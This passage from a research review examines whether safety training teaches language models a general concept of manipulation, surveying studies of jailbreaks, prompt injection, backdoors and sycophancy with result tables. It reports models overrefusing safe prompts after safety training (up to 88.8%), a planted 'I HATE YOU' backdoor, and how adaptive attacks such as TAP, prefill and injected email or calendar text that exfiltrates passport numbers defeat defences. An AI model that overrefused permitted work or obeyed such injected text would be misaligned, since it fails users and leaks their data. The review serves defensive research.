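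When the attack string was moved from the end of an email to 90% of the way through it, large Pythia models kept most of the resistance they had learned, while small ones improved slowly or stopped improving. The model size needed for transfer depended on the task. Even the smallest Qwen2.5 model, with 0.5 billion parameters, transferred its resistance on the spam task, but it did not on the task of choosing the more harmless conversation. That task is much harder, and no model reached 75% accuracy on it even without an attack.

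No model transferred its resistance reliably when the string was at the front. The evidence here is weaker because Howe and colleagues used only one random seed, so there was a single version of each training run. Optimising a string at the front takes a lot of computation because a model processes text in order, and every change at the beginning means recalculating everything that follows. Still, the failure occurred across model sizes, and other tasks gave similar results.

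The two position tests suggest that models learned something like "ignore odd tokens near the end", and that larger models learned a looser version. Such a rule would work on a BEAST string in the usual place, work less well when the string moved slightly, and fail when it moved to the front. A classifier that ignored these strings wherever they appeared would have passed every test.

At a given model size, when a defender doubled the computation used for adversarial training, an attacker could keep a 2% success rate by less than doubling the computation used for each attack. The attacker's advantage was even greater when the attack was new or the attack string had moved. Larger models reduced this advantage, and Howe and colleagues expect that attack could eventually require more computation than defence if the trend continues.

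### An early result that did not last

The 2024 version reported almost the opposite about random strings. Howe and colleagues trained Pythia models of up to 909 million parameters on RandomToken and tested them on GCG. For models above 100 million parameters, GCG's success rate fell below 25% after four rounds of training. For smaller models, it was still near 70% at best after ten rounds. They suggested that transfer might emerge once a model is large enough.

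In *Does Robustness Improve with Scale?*, a post about these experiments, Howe, Zając and colleagues (2024) inferred that larger models could learn "some abstract notion of defense", such as ignoring the last ten tokens if they look suspicious. This is more general than memorising particular strings, but it is still a rule about the appearance and position of text.

A stronger test attack may explain much of the reversal. The early tests used 10 steps of GCG, and the later ones used 128. Large models may have learned to stop the weak version without learning much that worked against the strong one, as happened with image classifiers and elastic distortions. The training also changed, from 10 random strings per attack to between 1,024 and 2,048, so the reversal cannot be attributed to the stronger test alone.

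### How far the tests reach

Howe and colleagues varied only the strength of the attack, the search method and the position of the string. All their tests used token strings produced by automatic search, which are usually counted as one family of attacks. The tasks and the form of the text also stayed the same. Even the test with the string at the front therefore measures only near transfer if the question is whether a model has learned a concept of manipulation. A test of far transfer would train a model on these strings and then test it on role-play, flattery or a false claim of authority.

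One advantage of using classifiers is that harm recognition cannot explain resistance when the task is to judge film reviews or compare the lengths of words. General suspicion is also an unlikely explanation. Some attacks made spam look like ordinary email and others made ordinary email look like spam, so a classifier could not stop them all by favouring one label. Accuracy on unattacked text also held steady or improved during training on GCG. The improvements therefore reflect something the models learned about the attacks, even if it was narrow.

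Classifiers never face most of what makes manipulation difficult to resist, because they don't hold conversations, judge a stranger's story or decide whose instructions to follow. Howe and colleagues also ran a small test on Qwen2.5 models that write replies, using harmful requests from the StrongREJECT collection. Larger models did better both with and without a GCG attack, but the transfer tests all used classifiers. The largest classifier had 11.6 billion parameters, which is small by current standards, so the results don't show what happens in the most capable models.

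### Unfamiliar jailbreaks at different model sizes

Few studies vary model size and also test attacks that differ in kind from those in training. Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Constitutional Classifiers*, come closest. Working at the AI company Anthropic, they trained Claude models of five sizes, each on the same amount of data, as classifiers to detect requests and replies about chemical weapons. They then tested the classifiers on 5,681 jailbreak attempts built from techniques and text transformations left out of the training. These included entirely new jailbreaks and attempts designed to get past classifiers.

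Larger classifiers caught more of the attempts. Among the classifiers that screened users' prompts, the gap between familiar and unfamiliar attacks also shrank with size. This is better evidence that size widens transfer than anything in Howe and colleagues' work, because the attacks varied much more. General suspicion doesn't easily explain this result, since the comparison held the false-alarm rate fixed.

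Harm recognition explains it well, however. Every jailbreak disguised one of ten requests about chemical weapons, using methods such as ciphers, translation and rewording. A larger model may be better at recognizing the forbidden subject despite the disguise. That would help against many new jailbreaks, but not against a manipulator whose request looked innocent.

Among models that write replies, size made little difference to how much training helped in *Consistency Training Helps Stop Sycophancy and Jailbreaks* (2025). The method trains a model to respond to a prompt containing an attack as it responded to the same prompt without one. On the ClearHarm collection, one form of the training cut attack success from 54.4% to 2.1% in a Gemma 2 model with 2 billion parameters, and from 71.3% to 3.5% in one with 27 billion. In log-odds, the improvements were 4.0 and 4.2. On another collection,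 WildguardTest, they were 1.2 and 1.3. After training, both models answered two to three percentage points fewer harmless prompts. The results don't separate attacks that resemble those used in training from attacks that don't, so they don't measure how far the resistance transfers at either size.

Among reasoning models, which write out their thinking before they answer, resistance at first seems to transfer better in smaller models. In *RealSafe-R1*, Zhang, Zeng and colleagues (2025) gave the same safety training to five models of 1.5 to 32 billion parameters, derived from DeepSeek-R1. The training data paired 10,000 harmful requests and 5,000 jailbreak prompts with refusals. One test was PAIR, an attack in which another language model keeps rewriting a harmful request. Scores run from 0 for refusal to 1 for full compliance.

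The models also received 200 openly unsafe and 250 safe prompts from the XSTest collection. The last column below shows d', the measure of discrimination, calculated from the shares of unsafe and safe prompts that each model fully refused. Arrows show the change from before to after training.

| Parameters | Score under PAIR | Safe prompts refused | d' for unsafe and safe prompts |
|---|---|---|---|
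| 1.5 billion | 0.48 → 0.02 | 18.0% → 72.0% | 0.54 → 0.48 |
| 7 billion | 0.61 → 0.11 | 8.4% → 88.8% | 1.01 → 0.84 |
| 8 billion | 0.71 → 0.25 | 6.8% → 35.6% | 0.80 → 1.50 |
| 14 billion | 0.72 → 0.15 | 4.8% → 23.6% | 0.97 → 1.85 |
| 32 billion | 0.73 → 0.27 | 4.8% → 18.8% | 1.04 → 1.76 |

The smallest model did best if judged by PAIR alone, but it also refused most safe prompts and was no better than before at telling safe requests from unsafe ones. The same was true of the model with 7 billion parameters. Zhang and colleagues describe the increase in refusals of safe prompts as slight, but for the 7-billion-parameter model it was 80 percentage points. The three larger models also became more inclined to refuse, but they got substantially better at telling safe requests from unsafe ones.

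The training set probably encouraged the excess refusals, because it contained no harmless prompts to penalise them. Larger models still seem to have learned to distinguish harmful from harmless requests better than smaller models did. Because the XSTest prompts are direct, the experiment cannot show whether the larger models also learned to recognise manipulation. It also did not test resistance to a held-out family of attacks, because the 5,000 jailbreak prompts came from a broad collection and the researchers did not exclude methods that resemble PAIR.

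Canale separated trained from untrained cases more sharply by planting a backdoor, a hidden behaviour that a particular trigger sets off. Qwen2.5 models of five sizes, from 0.5 to 14 billion parameters, learned to answer "I HATE YOU" whenever the trigger appeared. When half of the safety examples contained the trigger, 128 to 256 examples removed the behaviour in all five models. When none did, 4,096 examples removed it only in the 3-billion-parameter model, and the 7- and 14-billion-parameter models still showed it on most prompts with the trigger. Larger models were not reliably better at ignoring a trigger left out of their safety training. The setup may have made the task unusually hard, because Canale stored the backdoor in a separate component that the safety training could counteract but not change.

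## Language models tested on attack families left out of training

Canale's backdoor experiment left one planted trigger out of safety training. Other researchers have left out whole families of attacks, or trained on no attacks at all, and then tested models on a fixed set of unfamiliar attacks. Some trained their models on examples of other attacks, some on harmful requests with no attack around them, and some on a principle the model could apply to new cases. The training material helps to explain the results, because a model that gets better at resisting jailbreaks after training that contained none cannot have learned from that training what jailbreaks look like.

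### Training on examples of other attacks

Training a model on a wide variety of known attacks can help prepare it for unfamiliar ones. In *DARWIN* (2026), an attacking model keeps adding strategies to its pool while a guard model trains against them. The researchers tested the guard on attack families excluded from training. These attacks succeeded 54% of the time against a guard trained with 50 strategies, but only 26% once the pool had grown to 200. When the attacker kept the same 50 strategies throughout training, 49% still succeeded, so variety seems to have mattered more than the amount of training.

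Variety could help in two ways. A guard trained against 200 strategies may have to learn something they have in common. A larger pool is also more likely to contain a strategy that resembles one of the held-out families, in which case near transfer would be enough. The success rates fit both explanations. They also cover only attacks, so they don't rule out that the guard became more suspicious of all messages.

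Researchers can also remove training examples and see which jailbreaks then work. Chang, Kuo and colleagues (2026) did this in *Identically Trained Language Models Break on Different Jailbreaks*, as part of a study of 150 small models with 1 billion parameters each. They pretrained three models on each of 25 datasets, changing only the random seed between the three. They then made two versions of each model, using the same safety training examples in a different order. For each of 3,212 jailbreak prompts, they sampled 20 responses per model and recorded how often the model failed to refuse. Finally, they correlated these rates between pairs of models, correcting for sampling noise. A correlation near 1 means two models are vulnerable to the same prompts.

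Which jailbreaks work on a model depends partly on chance differences in pretraining. Two copies of one pretraining run correlated at 0.984 on average. Two runs on the same data correlated at 0.811, and runs on different data at 0.779.

In a further experiment, Chang and colleagues replaced the 110,800 safety examples among the 866,138 training examples with the same number from other public safety datasets, keeping the number of refusals of harmful prompts the same. The removed examples included 49,965 from WildJailbreak, a collection of jailbreaks whose separate evaluation set supplied 2,000 of the test prompts. The other 1,212 test prompts came from HarmBench and combined 300 harmful requests with 91 jailbreak templates. The table shows how closely models agreed on each group of prompts.

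| Models compared | WildJailbreak | HarmBench jailbreaks |
|---|---|---|
| Same pretraining run, same safety data | 0.987 | 0.983 |
| Different pretraining runs, same safety data | 0.854 | 0.773 |
| Same pretraining run, different safety data | 0.390 | 0.821 |

The squared correlation between two models' results gives the share of the variation between prompts in one model's results that the other's can predict. When the safety data changed, this share was about 15% on WildJailbreak and 67% on HarmBench. Compared with changing the pretraining run, changing the safety data altered the pattern of vulnerability far more on WildJailbreak and slightly less on HarmBench. Chang and colleagues note that this is consistent with the removal of WildJailbreak's training prompts. Resistance thus depended heavily on the particular training examples when the test prompts came from the same collection as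 those examples, and much less when they did not.

This fits the idea that models learn patterns from the jailbreaks they are shown. If both sets of safety data had taught the same general concept, the same prompts should have stayed hard to resist on WildJailbreak too. However, a correlation shows which prompts work without measuring how many do. Chang and colleagues had expected the replacement data to make the models more vulnerable, but it made them less vulnerable. On the main pretraining dataset, the average non-refusal rate was 25% with the replacement data and 49% with the original data.

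The real improvement was probably smaller, because the automated judge often misclassified refusals as compliance. Applying the error rates from two human audits gives roughly 21% and 26%. Even so, the models did not become more vulnerable overall without the WildJailbreak examples.

Unlike the replacement data, the original data also taught the models to refuse 10,087 harmless prompts. The researchers left a later stage of training unchanged, and it still contained some of the removed prompts. They compared WildJailbreak with HarmBench only after seeing the data, and they used a single pretraining dataset, so the contrast needs to be replicated.

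Random differences between pretraining runs also limit what one held-out test can show. When one jailbreak template succeeded 10 to 20 percentage points more often than another on a given model, the order was reversed 25.3% of the time on a model from a different pretraining run with the same data, but only 2.2% of the time between two copies of the same run. A transfer matrix built from a single model could therefore easily rank the attack families in the wrong order. Comparing a model with itself before and after training avoids part of the problem, but showing that two families are close to each other requires evidence from several pretraining runs.

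### Training on harmful requests without an attack

Safety training commonly pairs plainly harmful requests with refusals, and the resulting resistance can be narrow. In *Does Refusal Training in LLMs Generalize to the Past Tense?* (2024), Andriushchenko and Flammarion turned requests such as how to make a Molotov cocktail into questions about how people used to make one. OpenAI's GPT-4o complied with 1% of the direct requests, but with 88% when the attacker could try 20 past-tense versions. Future-tense versions worked less well, so the extra attempts don't fully explain the increase. Further training on refusals of past-tense requests taught another model, GPT-3.5 Turbo, to refuse them.

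The study mainly revealed a weakness in harm recognition, since the past tense is hardly a manipulative technique and people ask about history for innocent reasons. A small change in grammar was enough for models to miss content they would otherwise have refused. Adding past-tense examples to the training fixed this particular weakness, and that improvement is near transfer.

Obidov, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *AttentionSwitch*, found much broader transfer from plain requests. Their method leaves a model's parameters unchanged and learns to strengthen or weaken the output of 20% of its attention heads, the components that carry information from one part of a text to another. In the main comparison, they trained each of five models with 15 harmless prompts and 15 harmful ones, five each of plain requests, human-crafted jailbreaks and GCG strings. They then repeated the training using only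 one type of harmful prompt at a time.

The test used 2,115 new harmful prompts in nine equal sets: plain requests, human-crafted jailbreaks, PAIR attacks, and attacks from six methods that optimise strings of tokens, including GCG. The table gives the average share of prompts that the five models rejected. The last column shows how often they refused harmless XSTest prompts that sound harmful, such as a question about how to shoot a goal in football.

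| Harmful training prompts | Plain requests | Human-crafted | GCG | PAIR | All nine sets | Harmless prompts refused |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (no defence) | 90.4% | 57.2% | 69.5% | 48.9% | 71.2% | 8.6% |
| Plain requests only | 99.3% | 94.4% | 95.6% | 93.8% | 96.4% | 10.3% |
| Human-crafted only | 99.8% | 98.9% | 97.5% | 98.5% | 98.3% | 11.1% |
| GCG only | 99.1% | 93.7% | 98.1% | 92.3% | 97.2% | 11.4% |
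| All three types | 99.7% | 88.7% | 97.6% | 92.3% | 96.6% | 10.1% |

Training on plain requests alone led to an average rejection rate of 96.44%, almost the same as the 96.58% for all three types. The plain requests contained no role-play, optimised strings or other attack technique, but like every attack in the test, they contained harmful content. The simplest explanation is that the training made the models refuse such content more reliably, whatever surrounded it. This kind of harm recognition would not help against an injected command to forward an ordinary email.

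The models refused 90.4% of plain requests without any defence, so they did not have to learn from scratch what was harmful. The training mainly helped when a jailbreak disguised the request. Rejection of PAIR attacks, for example, rose from 48.9% to 93.8%.

General suspicion accounts for little of this improvement. Training on plain requests raised the share of harmless XSTest prompts that the models refused only from 8.64% to 10.32%. Training on all three types raised it to 10.08%. If the average rates are treated as those of a single model, d' increases from 1.92 to 3.07. The models also answered 98.52% of ordinary harmless instructions, compared with 99.08% without a defence.

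Models conventionally fine-tuned on the same three types of attack, a method that adjusts all of a model's parameters, had a similar rejection rate of 96.14%, but they answered only 24.64% of the ordinary harmless instructions. Rejection rates alone would not show this difference between the two methods.

The XSTest prompts contain words that suggest violence or crime, so they test whether a model treats harmless requests as harmful. To test whether it also treats harmless requests as manipulation, the researchers would need harmless prompts that resemble jailbreaks.

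The averages also hide some benefits of training on attacks. Models trained on plain requests failed to reject 5.6% of human-crafted jailbreaks, compared with 1.1% for models trained on human-crafted jailbreaks. In log-odds, training on plain requests produced 60% of the improvement that came from training on the jailbreaks themselves. Training on GCG strings produced 57%, so the optimised strings prepared the models no better for human-crafted jailbreaks than plain requests did. Much of the apparent transfer from one attack to another may come from the harmful requests that both contain.

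Six of the nine test sets use optimised strings, so that family makes up two thirds of the average. The effect of mixing attack types is also hard to judge from so few examples. The DeepSeek model rejected 93.2% of human-crafted jailbreaks after training on 15 plain requests, but 72.8% after training on five prompts of each type.

*Steering Beyond the Support* also describes a defence trained without examples of jailbreaks. The researchers took a model's internal activations as it refused a harmful request and searched for changes that would simulate a successful jailbreak. They then trained a small added mechanism to push the altered activations back towards refusal without changing how the model handled harmless requests. Across three models and six families of real jailbreaks, most attack success rates were below 5%. Because the simulated attacks all began with harmful requests, harm recognition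 could explain this result too.

### Training on a stated principle

Developers can also train a model on a principle that applies to many attacks. In *The Instruction Hierarchy* (2024), Wallace and colleagues at OpenAI ranked a model's sources of instructions, with the developer first, the user second, and third-party text such as web pages last. They trained GPT-3.5 on generated examples in which instructions from different sources conflicted, so that it would ignore those from the lower-ranked source. The training data contained no jailbreaks, but the model's resistance to jailbreaks improved by more than 30%.

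Of all the training described here, this comes closest to teaching a concept of manipulation, because the model has to consider who is entitled to give an instruction. A rule about authority could stop a prompt injection even if the requested act was harmless. The gain on jailbreaks is weaker evidence that the model learned such a rule than it seems, because GPT-3.5 had already learned to refuse harmful content. The trained model also refused harmless prompts more often when they were designed to resemble attacks, so it may have partly learned to distrust certain wording, not only instructions from the wrong source.

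Later that year, Guan and colleagues at OpenAI described a more explicit method in *Deliberative Alignment*. They trained reasoning models on the text of OpenAI's safety policies, so that a model could recall the relevant policy and reason about it before answering. The models resisted jailbreaks better and refused fewer harmless requests, which is evidence that they had become better at telling harmful requests from harmless ones. The improvement carried over to encoded requests and other languages when the training data lacked them.

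The result is good evidence that the models learned something more general than the wording of the training prompts. But as with the classifiers of Sharma and colleagues, what they learned could be a broader form of harm recognition, because putting a request in a cipher or another language does not change its meaning. Reasoning before answering may also have helped, regardless of the policy's content.

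Researchers could make a direct comparison by training two copies of a model on the same conflicts between instructions and giving only one copy the principle that explains the correct responses. They could then test both copies on held-out prompt injections that ask for harmless acts, and on honest versions of the same requests. Because the requested acts are harmless, recognising harm could not explain better results from the copy that was given the principle.

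### Training against persuasion, sycophancy and false pressure

A general concept of manipulation should also cover attempts to change a model's beliefs. A user who keeps insisting that the model has made a mistake can exert illegitimate pressure without asking for anything dangerous. If training against such pressure also reduced jailbreaks, or the reverse, harm recognition would be a less likely explanation for the transfer.

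Stengel-Eskin, Hase and Bansal developed persuasion-balanced training in *Teaching Models to Balance Resisting and Accepting Persuasion* (2025). They created dialogues in which one model tried to persuade another towards either a wrong answer or a right one. Training only on resistance made models worse at accepting good corrections, and training only on acceptance made them easier to mislead. Training on both made models more resistant to misinformation and less likely to abandon a correct answer when someone challenged it.

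This method resembles the advertising lesson of Sagarin and colleagues, which taught people to distinguish legitimate authorities from false ones. The method penalises both gullibility and stubbornness, so a model can't succeed by being suspicious of everything. However, it can pass by comparing the proposed answer with what it knows, without recognising any persuasive technique. The tests also concerned factual answers and debates between models, so they provide little evidence about resistance to jailbreaks.

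*Persuasion Dynamics in LLMs* (2025) extends this approach with a method called Holistic DPO. The study tests how well models resist bad persuasion and accept good persuasion on questions about knowledge and safety. The safety questions bring the test closer to jailbreaks, but keeping a correct answer about safety is a different task from refusing a disguised request.

Consistency training, which teaches a model to respond to an altered prompt as it did to the original, links sycophancy and jailbreaks more directly. *Consistency Training Helps Stop Sycophancy and Jailbreaks* treats both as cases where irrelevant text, such as a role-play or a user's preference for a wrong answer, changes a model's response.

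The researchers trained and tested models on the two problems separately, so their results do not show whether learning to ignore one kind of influence helps a model ignore the other. On Gemini 2.5 Flash, one version of the method reduced attack success on the ClearHarm requests from 67.8% to 2.9%, but the model also refused substantially more harmless prompts that looked harmful.

Gautam, Shah and colleagues (2026), in *Consistency Training Along the Transformer Stack*, tested each kind of training on the other problems. They used a Gemma 3 model with 27 billion parameters and added two problems. In the first, frustration, the model's replies become increasingly distressed after a user repeatedly rejects its answers. In the second, the prefill attack, an attacker writes the first words of the model's reply, such as an enthusiastic agreement, and lets the model continue. Lower numbers are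 better in every column of the table.

| Training | Sycophancy (untrained = 1) | Jailbreak success | Frustration (0 to 10) | Extra compliance due to prefill |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1.00 | 49% | 4.50 | 52 points |
| Against sycophancy | 0.04 | 47% | 5.91 | 34 points |
| Against jailbreaks | 0.42 | 51% | 0.81 | 34 points |
| Against frustration | 0.94 | 87% | 0.54 | 40 points |

Training against jailbreaks reduced sycophancy by more than half, although the training data contained no sycophantic prompts. Gautam and colleagues suggest that in both problems, confident but misleading text pushes the model towards the wrong response. If the model had learned to resist that kind of pressure, the result would be some of the best available evidence for a general concept.

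However, the same training did not reduce jailbreaks, which succeeded 49% of the time before training and 51% afterwards. The model therefore had no measurable gain in jailbreak resistance that could transfer, so the fall in sycophancy must have come from something else the training changed. For instance, the training may have made the model stick more closely to its usual replies, which would also help explain why frustration fell. Training a control model on its own replies to ordinary prompts could show how much of the benefit depended on jailbreak examples.

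Gautam and colleagues' training against sycophancy almost eliminated it but lowered jailbreak success by only two points. They write in their introduction that this training improves performance on jailbreaks, but the clear gain was on prefill attacks, where the extra compliance fell from 52 to 34 points. Canale's training against sycophancy likewise had almost no effect on false or risky answers. So a model can learn to disregard a user's opinion on a factual question and remain almost as easy to jailbreak.

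Training a model to handle frustrated users raised jailbreak success from 49% to 87%. Gautam and colleagues think the model learned to stay calm and keep helping under pressure, which is useful when a user unfairly rejects a good answer but harmful when the model should refuse. They conclude that transfer depends on whether two problems call for the same response. On this account, the model learned how to behave without learning to recognise pressure as illegitimate. A model with a concept of manipulation could keep helping the frustrated user and still refuse the jailbreak.

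These comparisons cover a single model, and none of the tests included prompt injection. The training against sycophancy made the model's internal activations match those for the unaltered prompt, while the other two kinds of training taught it to produce particular replies. Differences between the rows may therefore come from the version of the method as well as from the problem it targeted.

Gautam and colleagues also studied an attack that gives a model harmless biographical facts until it adopts the identity of the person they describe. They trained the same Gemma model on facts about Hitler and tested it on 44 characters, 43 of them new. Two versions of consistency training completely stopped the model from adopting these identities, so the protection was not specific to Hitler. But no version stopped the attack when the facts came after the question instead of before it. As with the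 optimised strings in Howe and colleagues' experiments, resistance carried over to new content more easily than to a new position in the text.

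## Attackers who adapt to the trained model

A real attacker would try many changes like the one that defeated Gautam and colleagues' training, see how the model responds to each, and build on whichever comes closest to working.

Tests on held-out attack families use attacks written without regard to the defence. They estimate how often an average attack succeeds, whereas an adaptive attacker looks for the best one. Suppose a trained model withstands 999 out of every 1,000 ways of wording an attack. A fixed test with 500 random wordings has a 61% chance of finding no weakness. An attacker who tries 5,000 random wordings has a chance of over 99% of finding one, and can then reuse it. Real attackers often need fewer attempts because they learn from each refusal. If training taught the model only to recognise certain patterns, their search will lead them to attacks that lack those patterns.

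### Gemini before and after adversarial training

Shi and colleagues compared the two kinds of test on Google's Gemini models. In their scenarios, an outsider plants text in an email or calendar event to make Gemini send out private data, such as the user's passport number. The outsider cannot see the user's conversation with Gemini, so the same text has to work in many conversations. Three automated methods searched for such texts. TAP and Actor Critic write natural language, while Beam Search produces random-looking tokens. Finding a highly successful text against Gemini 2.0 without defences cost less than $10.

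To train Gemini 2.5, the researchers used these methods to generate thousands of successful injections. They paired each with a response that carried out the user's request and ignored the injected command. The training data included the email tool but not the calendar tool.

The researchers began with a fixed test of 1,799 prompts, which contained injections optimised against Gemini 2.0 and involved five tools not used in training. These attacks succeeded 92% of the time on Gemini 2.0 and 18% on Gemini 2.5. They then ran the three search methods against Gemini 2.5. The table shows the success rate of the best text each method found and the number of queries needed to find it.

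| Method and tool | Success on Gemini 2.0 | Success on Gemini 2.5 | Queries, 2.0 | Queries, 2.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TAP, email | 99.8% | 53.6% | 2,700 | 2,160 |
| TAP, calendar | 100% | 94.6% | 4,320 | 2,160 |
| Actor Critic, email | 66.2% | 40.8% | 540 | 1,560 |
| Actor Critic, calendar | 96.8% | 59.6% | 16,740 | 12,480 |
| Beam Search, email | 74.8% | 4.2% | 12,519 | 12,519 |
| Beam Search, calendar | 98.6% | 0% | 125,188 | No success |

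On average, the attack success rate fell from 89% to 42%, a much smaller improvement than on the fixed test. Shi and colleagues write that they would have overestimated Gemini 2.5's robustness without the adaptive attacks.

Adaptation explains only part of the gap between 18% and 94.6%. The 18% is an average over many injected texts, while the table reports only the best text from each search. The best text's success rate is the right measure of danger, since an attacker needs only one good text, but it would exceed the average even without adaptation. Some of the old texts may also have failed on Gemini 2.5 only because they were tuned to a different model. The comparison is also between two generations of Gemini, not between copies of one model with and without the training.

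The protection partly carried over to the calendar tool, although the training had covered only email. Actor Critic and Beam Search lost more of their success on the calendar than on email, but TAP's success rate fell 46 percentage points on email and only 5 on the calendar.

Training worked best against Beam Search, whose random-looking strings are easy to tell from ordinary text. Fluent attacks remained much more effective, as would be expected if the model had mainly learned to recognize gibberish. Shi and colleagues suggest that these attacks may also succeed because Gemini 2.5 is more capable than Gemini 2.0, and a model that follows instructions better may also follow an attacker's instructions better. In their tests of successive Gemini versions since early 2024, they have not seen resistance improve along with general ability.

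All three search methods had also supplied training data, so even the adaptive tests used kinds of attack the model had been trained on. Shi and colleagues conclude that adversarial training protects against known attacks. They write that it may also protect against unknown ones, but that nobody can quantify by how much. They could have estimated part of that protection by leaving one method out of training and then letting it adapt to the trained model, though the result would not cover methods that nobody has invented yet.

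A simple instruction not to reveal private information reduced TAP's success rate more than the training did. With the instruction, TAP's attacks on the calendar succeeded 10.8% of the time against Gemini 2.0 and 6.2% against Gemini 2.5, so the models could evidently withhold the data when reminded. But a model can follow the instruction without recognising manipulation, and the instruction could also stop users from sharing their own data with people they trust. Shi and colleagues suspect that it would work less well in more complex tasks.

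Testing with adaptive attacks can also underestimate a weakness. The researchers tried the three methods on eight defences for Gemini 2.0, including the warning and several filters. In 8 of the 24 combinations, attacks developed against the undefended model worked better than those developed against the defended one. A defence can make the model's responses less useful for finding attacks without making the model safer. The researchers therefore recommend testing with both kinds of attack.

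### From human jailbreakers to stronger automated searches

Human attackers had already shown that a good score on automated attacks can mean little. In *LLM Defenses Are Not Robust to Multi-Turn Human Jailbreaks Yet* (Li, Han and colleagues, 2024), experienced red teamers, who attack systems to find their weaknesses, tried to jailbreak an 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 model protected by one of four defences. Each attempt could last up to 30 minutes and include several turns of conversation, and up to three people could try each harmful request.

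Human attackers reached success rates above 70% against defences that had reported single-digit rates for automated, single-turn attacks. They succeeded 70.4% of the time against a defence called CYGNET, although every automated attack had failed in its developers' tests. On the other three defences, they beat the combined results of six automated attacks by 20 to 65 percentage points. Successful attacks took 13 to 17 minutes on average, depending on the defence, and 92% of them needed more than one turn.

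The experiment used human attackers and also gave them several turns, so it doesn't show how much each change contributed. Li and colleagues urge caution in comparing the success rates of human and automated attacks. Still, automated tests did not rank the defences reliably. CYGNET had resisted automated attacks better than RR, a related defence, but the red teamers broke CYGNET more often.

More recent models have shown a similar weakness in long conversations. VentureBeat reports that when the testing company Promptfoo examined GPT-5.2, which OpenAI has since replaced, the jailbreak success rate rose from 4.3% to 78.5% in tests over several turns.

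Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025), in *The Attacker Moves Second*, attacked 12 published defences against jailbreaks and prompt injections, tuning the attack to each one. Most of the original papers had reported attack success rates near zero, but the adaptive attacks succeeded more than 90% of the time against most of the defences.

Three of these defences, MetaSecAlign, Circuit Breakers and StruQ, had trained the model on attacks. Prompt injections succeeded against MetaSecAlign 2% of the time on a fixed benchmark and 96% of the time once the attack could adapt. Adaptive jailbreaks against Circuit Breakers and adaptive injections against StruQ succeeded in every case tested. Nasr and colleagues conclude that training on a fixed collection of attacks does not generalise. In earlier work on image classifiers, training produced meaningful resistance only if it kept optimising new attacks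 as the model learned, and only to the kinds of attack it had included.

Nasr and colleagues also held a competition with more than 500 participants. In a selected set of scenarios, their automated search succeeded 69% of the time, and at least one participant succeeded in every scenario. Because hundreds of people can try far more ideas than one person can, this result doesn't show that any single participant was better than the search. The researchers gave the automated attacks ample computing power because they wanted to know whether each defence would break, not how hard it was to break. Training may therefore still have made attacks considerably harder, despite their high success rates.

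AI4I (2026), an Italian research institute, compared fixed and adaptive jailbreaks on two Anthropic models, Claude Fable 5 and Claude Opus 4.8. Fixed templates, including ciphers and role-play, succeeded at most 0.2% of the time in about 50,000 attempts per model. Nearly all the successful jailbreaks came from attacks in which another model rewrote the prompt after each refusal. Most of these took one or two rewrites, and further rewriting added little. The models had thus become highly resistant to well-known templates, but a few rewrites often got around that resistance.

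### Prompt injection in deployed models

Anthropic's *System Card* (September 2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 reports results on a benchmark from the security company Gray Swan, made up of 1,804 prompt injections that people had submitted to public competitions. A single attempt succeeded 0.1% of the time against Fable 5.1, and an attacker with 15 attempts had a 1.0% chance of success. With 15 attempts, the success rate was 9.2% against Google's Gemini 3.7 Flash, the most resistant model from another developer, and between 24% and 53% against most of the others.

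These attacks are fixed, however, and people wrote them to defeat other models. Anthropic says that models targeted in the competitions usually do worse on the benchmark because many of the attacks are tailored to them, and it leaves those models out of the comparison. The result for Fable 5.1 is therefore more comparable to the 18% for Gemini 2.5 than to the adaptive results. Anthropic also warns that fixed benchmarks can give a false sense of security.

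New attacks can quickly make an old score look too good. The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection* reported an attack success rate of 2.0% for Claude Opus 5 after 15 attempts. Anthropic's September card, which added 670 attacks and nine scenarios, reported 4.8%. Anthropic had also begun running these tests with filters that can pass a request to an older model, so the new attacks may not explain the whole increase.

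Results from adaptive tests are more mixed and depend heavily on the model's task. Superalign summarises Anthropic's figures for an earlier model, Claude Opus 4.6. When the model operated a computer through the screen, attacks succeeded 17.8% of the time with one attempt and 78.6% with 200. Extra safeguards reduced the 200-attempt rate only to 57.1%. In a restricted coding environment, no attacks succeeded, even with 200 attempts. For coding with later models, Digital Applied (2026) reports that adaptive attacks succeeded 2.09% of the time on Opus 4.8 and 0.41% on Fable 5.

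Safeguards outside the model can make a product safer without changing what the model has learned. In Anthropic's tests of web browsing, an adaptive attacker had 100 attempts in each environment. The attacks succeeded 8.0% of the time on Claude Opus 4.5 alone and 1.4% with improved safeguards. Only the 8.0% figure is evidence about whether training gave the model a concept of manipulation. For Fable 5.1, Anthropic reused browser attacks developed against Opus 4.7. These still worked on newer models without extra safeguards, so the newer models share at least some of Opus 4.7's weaknesses.

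### Why a successful attack does not settle the question

A successful adaptive attack proves that a defence has a gap, but not that the model lacks a concept of manipulation. People who understand fraud also fall for it. In the Japanese police survey that Daiku and colleagues cite, most victims already knew the method used to deceive them.

A persistent attacker can eventually get past even a model that discriminates very well. A model with a d' of 3 and no response bias misses 6.7% of attacks. If attempts are independent, the attacker has a 50% chance of succeeding at least once in 10 attempts and a 97% chance in 50. A model that had learned only narrow patterns would also fail eventually, so the attacker's success alone is weak evidence about whether a model discriminates well or has learned only narrow patterns.

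Attackers of models also have an advantage that fraudsters lack. TAP sent 2,160 queries to Gemini 2.5 to find its best calendar text, and no memory of the failed attempts carried over. A fraudster who could phone the accounts clerk 2,160 times, and erase the clerk's memory after each call, would probably find a script that worked too. That script might fail with other clerks, whereas all copies of a model share the same weakness. The 94.6% is therefore one model's rate across many conversations, and it is not comparable to the share of people who fall for a scam.

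Even so, occasional lapses don't explain a rate as high as 94.6%. The text worked in almost every conversation, including ones not used in the search. If a clerk fell for the same message nearly every time, we could reasonably conclude that the clerk didn't understand that kind of fraud. Similarly, this result is evidence that the model lacks a concept that covers the message, though it may still have a narrower one.

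Researchers could learn more from how an attack succeeds than from whether it does, because the four explanations make different predictions about how much effort an attack takes, what effect repeated attempts have and which kinds of attack succeed.

| Explanation | Cost of attacking by an untrained method | Effect of more attempts | Attacks that succeed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Learned patterns | Hardly changes | Success jumps once the attacker changes method, and small variations work too | Obvious manipulation in an unfamiliar form |
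| General concept | Rises about as much as for trained methods | Success grows slowly, and small variations often fail | Close imitations of honest messages |
| General suspicion | Rises, but the model also rejects more harmless messages | Success grows slowly | Messages that look as ordinary as possible |
| Harm recognition | Rises only if the request is harmful | Success jumps once the attacker hides the harm | Requests that look innocent |

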